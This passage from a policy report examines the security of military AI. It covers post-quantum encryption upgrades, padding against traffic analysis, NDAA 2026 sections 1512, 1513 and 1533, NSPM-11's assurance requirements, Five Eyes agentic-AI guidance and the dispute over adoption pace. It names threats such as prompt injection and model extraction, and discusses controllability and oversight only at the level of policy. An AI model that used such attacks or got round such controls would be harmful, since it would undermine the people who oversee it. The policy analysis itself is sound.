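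Outsiders cannot tell which military links are exposed, if any. The NSA's guidance tells operators to find and remove several methods, but it does not call them broken. None is approved for US national security systems, though the instruction to search for them suggests that some are in use anyway.

There is also some doubt, though less, about the replacement standards. Days earlier, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The attack has no practical effect today, but the company said it was "somewhat less confident" in the two standards over the long run (Otto, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026). The NSA left the standards in place. Eight technology companies supported the faster move in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

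Both findings are reasons to prefer equipment whose encryption the owner can replace. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods. For the wider federal government, Otto reports a deadline of 2030, while Matishak and Martin report 2035, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Older military equipment is the hardest to convert because some of it cannot be updated.

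Delay in replacing old encryption matters even if nobody can break it yet, because the NSA says adversaries are already storing encrypted data to decrypt later. If a war plan must stay secret for ten years and a force takes four years to replace its encryption, the old encryption has to hold for fourteen years to protect the last plan sent under it. A message about tomorrow's patrol needs to stay secret only until the patrol is over. Prompts and planning documents sent to AI systems probably include both long-term and short-term secrets.

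None of these upgrades hides externals. The post-quantum standards change how two machines agree on a secret key and prove their identity. The cipher that then protects the conversation can stay the same, so each encrypted piece of a streamed answer keeps its size. Even if a new cipher added 20 bytes to every piece, the differences in size between pieces would not change, and those differences reveal the word lengths.

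A force therefore needs both encryption and padding. Padding protects little if the encryption has failed, because an enemy can read the messages. Even with perfect encryption, an enemy can tell from the traffic on an unpadded link when the staff is busy.

### What the rules require

The US National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, the annual law that sets defence policy, became law on 18 December 2025. Three of its sections deal with the security and assessment of AI, and NSPM-11 added further orders in June:

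| Rule | Main requirement | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1512 | A department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity, then a report to Congress on how well current practice works | Mid-June 2026 for the policy; 31 August 2026 for the report |
| Section 1513 | A security framework for companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department | Mid-June 2026 for a progress update |
| Section 1533 | A team to build a framework for assessing AI models, then assessments of major systems | June 2026 for the team; 2028 for the assessments |
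| NSPM-11 | Baseline security practices and standard testing methods | 3 October 2026 to submit them for review |

Section 1512 requires the policy to address threats including tampering, prompt injection, model extraction and attacks through suppliers (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025). It does not name traffic analysis. Officials could interpret "data leakage", which is on the list, to cover it, but nothing obliges them to. The section also requires the report to Congress to cover unauthorised AI software, including models from foreign countries of concern.

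Section 1513 focuses on theft and tampering. Its strictest requirements must give the most capable systems protection similar to that for national security systems. It also requires the Secretary to weigh the "costs of slowing the development and deployment" of AI against the benefits of security, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). The law does not settle how much delay is acceptable for better security.

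Section 1533 required the assessment team to be in place by June 2026 (WilmerHale, *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*, 2025). The department's chief AI officer leads the team, which ends by 2030 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*, 2025). That officer's organisation also promotes AI use, so the team is less independent than an outside survey would be.

The assurance pillar of NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It also requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable a system that troops depend on, or substantially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This last requirement reflects the quarrel with Anthropic, and contracts can partly meet it. Robustness is harder to secure by contract because the memorandum defines it to include performance outside the conditions a system was built for.

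Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum neither names an office responsible for assurance nor directs money to it. They are partly right. The memorandum assigns the testing methods and the security baseline to named officials, including the director of the NSA, but it makes no single office responsible for the whole pillar.

Allied governments have issued advice rather than orders. On 1 May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (NCSC-NZ, 2026). It was their first joint guidance on AI agents, according to Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026). It sorts the risks into five groups: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. A summary, *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance* (2026), says it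 advises organisations never to give agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk tasks. In December 2025 the NSA had also joined in issuing guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and power lines.

### What forces have done

There is much less public evidence of practice than of rules. Durham-Ruiz said that Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces, was working on a register of its AI models and a way to track who has access to them. Every other measure depends on a register, because a command cannot test, replace or restrict a model it doesn't know it has. She was describing a plan, and said it was needed because so many well-intentioned people had been helping.

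Other evidence suggests that orders are not always carried out. No public source shows how many agents on GenAI.mil stay within the limits the Five Eyes advise. The Pentagon set a July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, but Kane and Chaudhry report that it missed the deadline and has said nothing about the projects' status.

A missed deadline for demonstrations doesn't show that the security work is also late. The security policy, the report to Congress and the testing methods may exist but be classified or under review. A law or memorandum that sets a deadline is evidence of what its writers wanted, but it takes a test result, an audit or a leaked document to show what soldiers actually use.

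### The dispute over pace

Many defence officials think slow adoption is the greater danger. Robert Shaffer, the deputy director of intelligence at US Space Command, called adoption "the toughest challenge for us". General Caine said at Vanderbilt University that the armed forces must "become early adopters", according to The Record's *Pentagon grapples with securing AI as it moves toward autonomous warfare*. He also wanted better contracts, because the existing ones suit fixed hardware better than software that needs constant security updates.

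There is some evidence for adopting military AI quickly. SecurityWeek describes a study of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used AI to target artillery as efficiently as the best American unit in recent history with 2,000 fewer people. A smaller staff may also be harder to detect, which would give early adopters some protection. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argues that the American military advantage may depend on how fast the country builds and adopts AI systems. The artillery study is evidence that AI can save labour, but not that delaying adoption by a few months for testing would lose a war.

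Critics reply that evaluation has not kept up. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York, says the Pentagon has sharply cut its testing of major weapons systems, and doubts that the department can get enough data from suppliers to check proprietary AI. After NSPM-11, Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI was leaving Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. Tech Policy Press adds that renting a system such as Maven gives the Army less reason to develop the skills to understand the system's risks. Kane and Chaudhry welcome the removal of old barriers but think the department lacks the staff and facilities to judge what it is buying.

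The two sides disagree mainly about how often testing would catch a serious fault and how soon a force would notice the fault without testing. Suppose a staff makes 100 decisions a day with a model that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and a new model would be wrong 8 per cent of the time. Waiting 60 days to test the new model would lead to 120 extra errors. If the new model has a hidden fault that makes it wrong 15 per cent of the time, and nobody notices for 180 days, fielding it untested would cause 900 extra errors. Fielding it at once is then better only if the chance of such a fault is below about 12 per cent. If the staff would notice within 18 days, the fault would cause only 90 extra errors and the threshold would rise to 57 per cent.

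The example assumes that testing always finds the fault and that all errors are equally bad, which is untrue of targeting. Lawmakers have asked the Pentagon whether AI played a part in a deadly strike on an Iranian school at the start of the 2026 war. One such error may outweigh hundreds of mistakes in supply orders. It may therefore be reasonable to field a drafting tool within days and a targeting tool only after months, but a single 30-day goal for new models treats them the same.

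Legislation may narrow part of the disagreement. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, Congress and the Pentagon largely agree on protecting AI from cyberattack, but the department may apply the wider assessment framework with less attention to safety than the text suggests. A House Armed Services Committee draft of the 2027 defence act includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, as well as a framework for deploying models rapidly.
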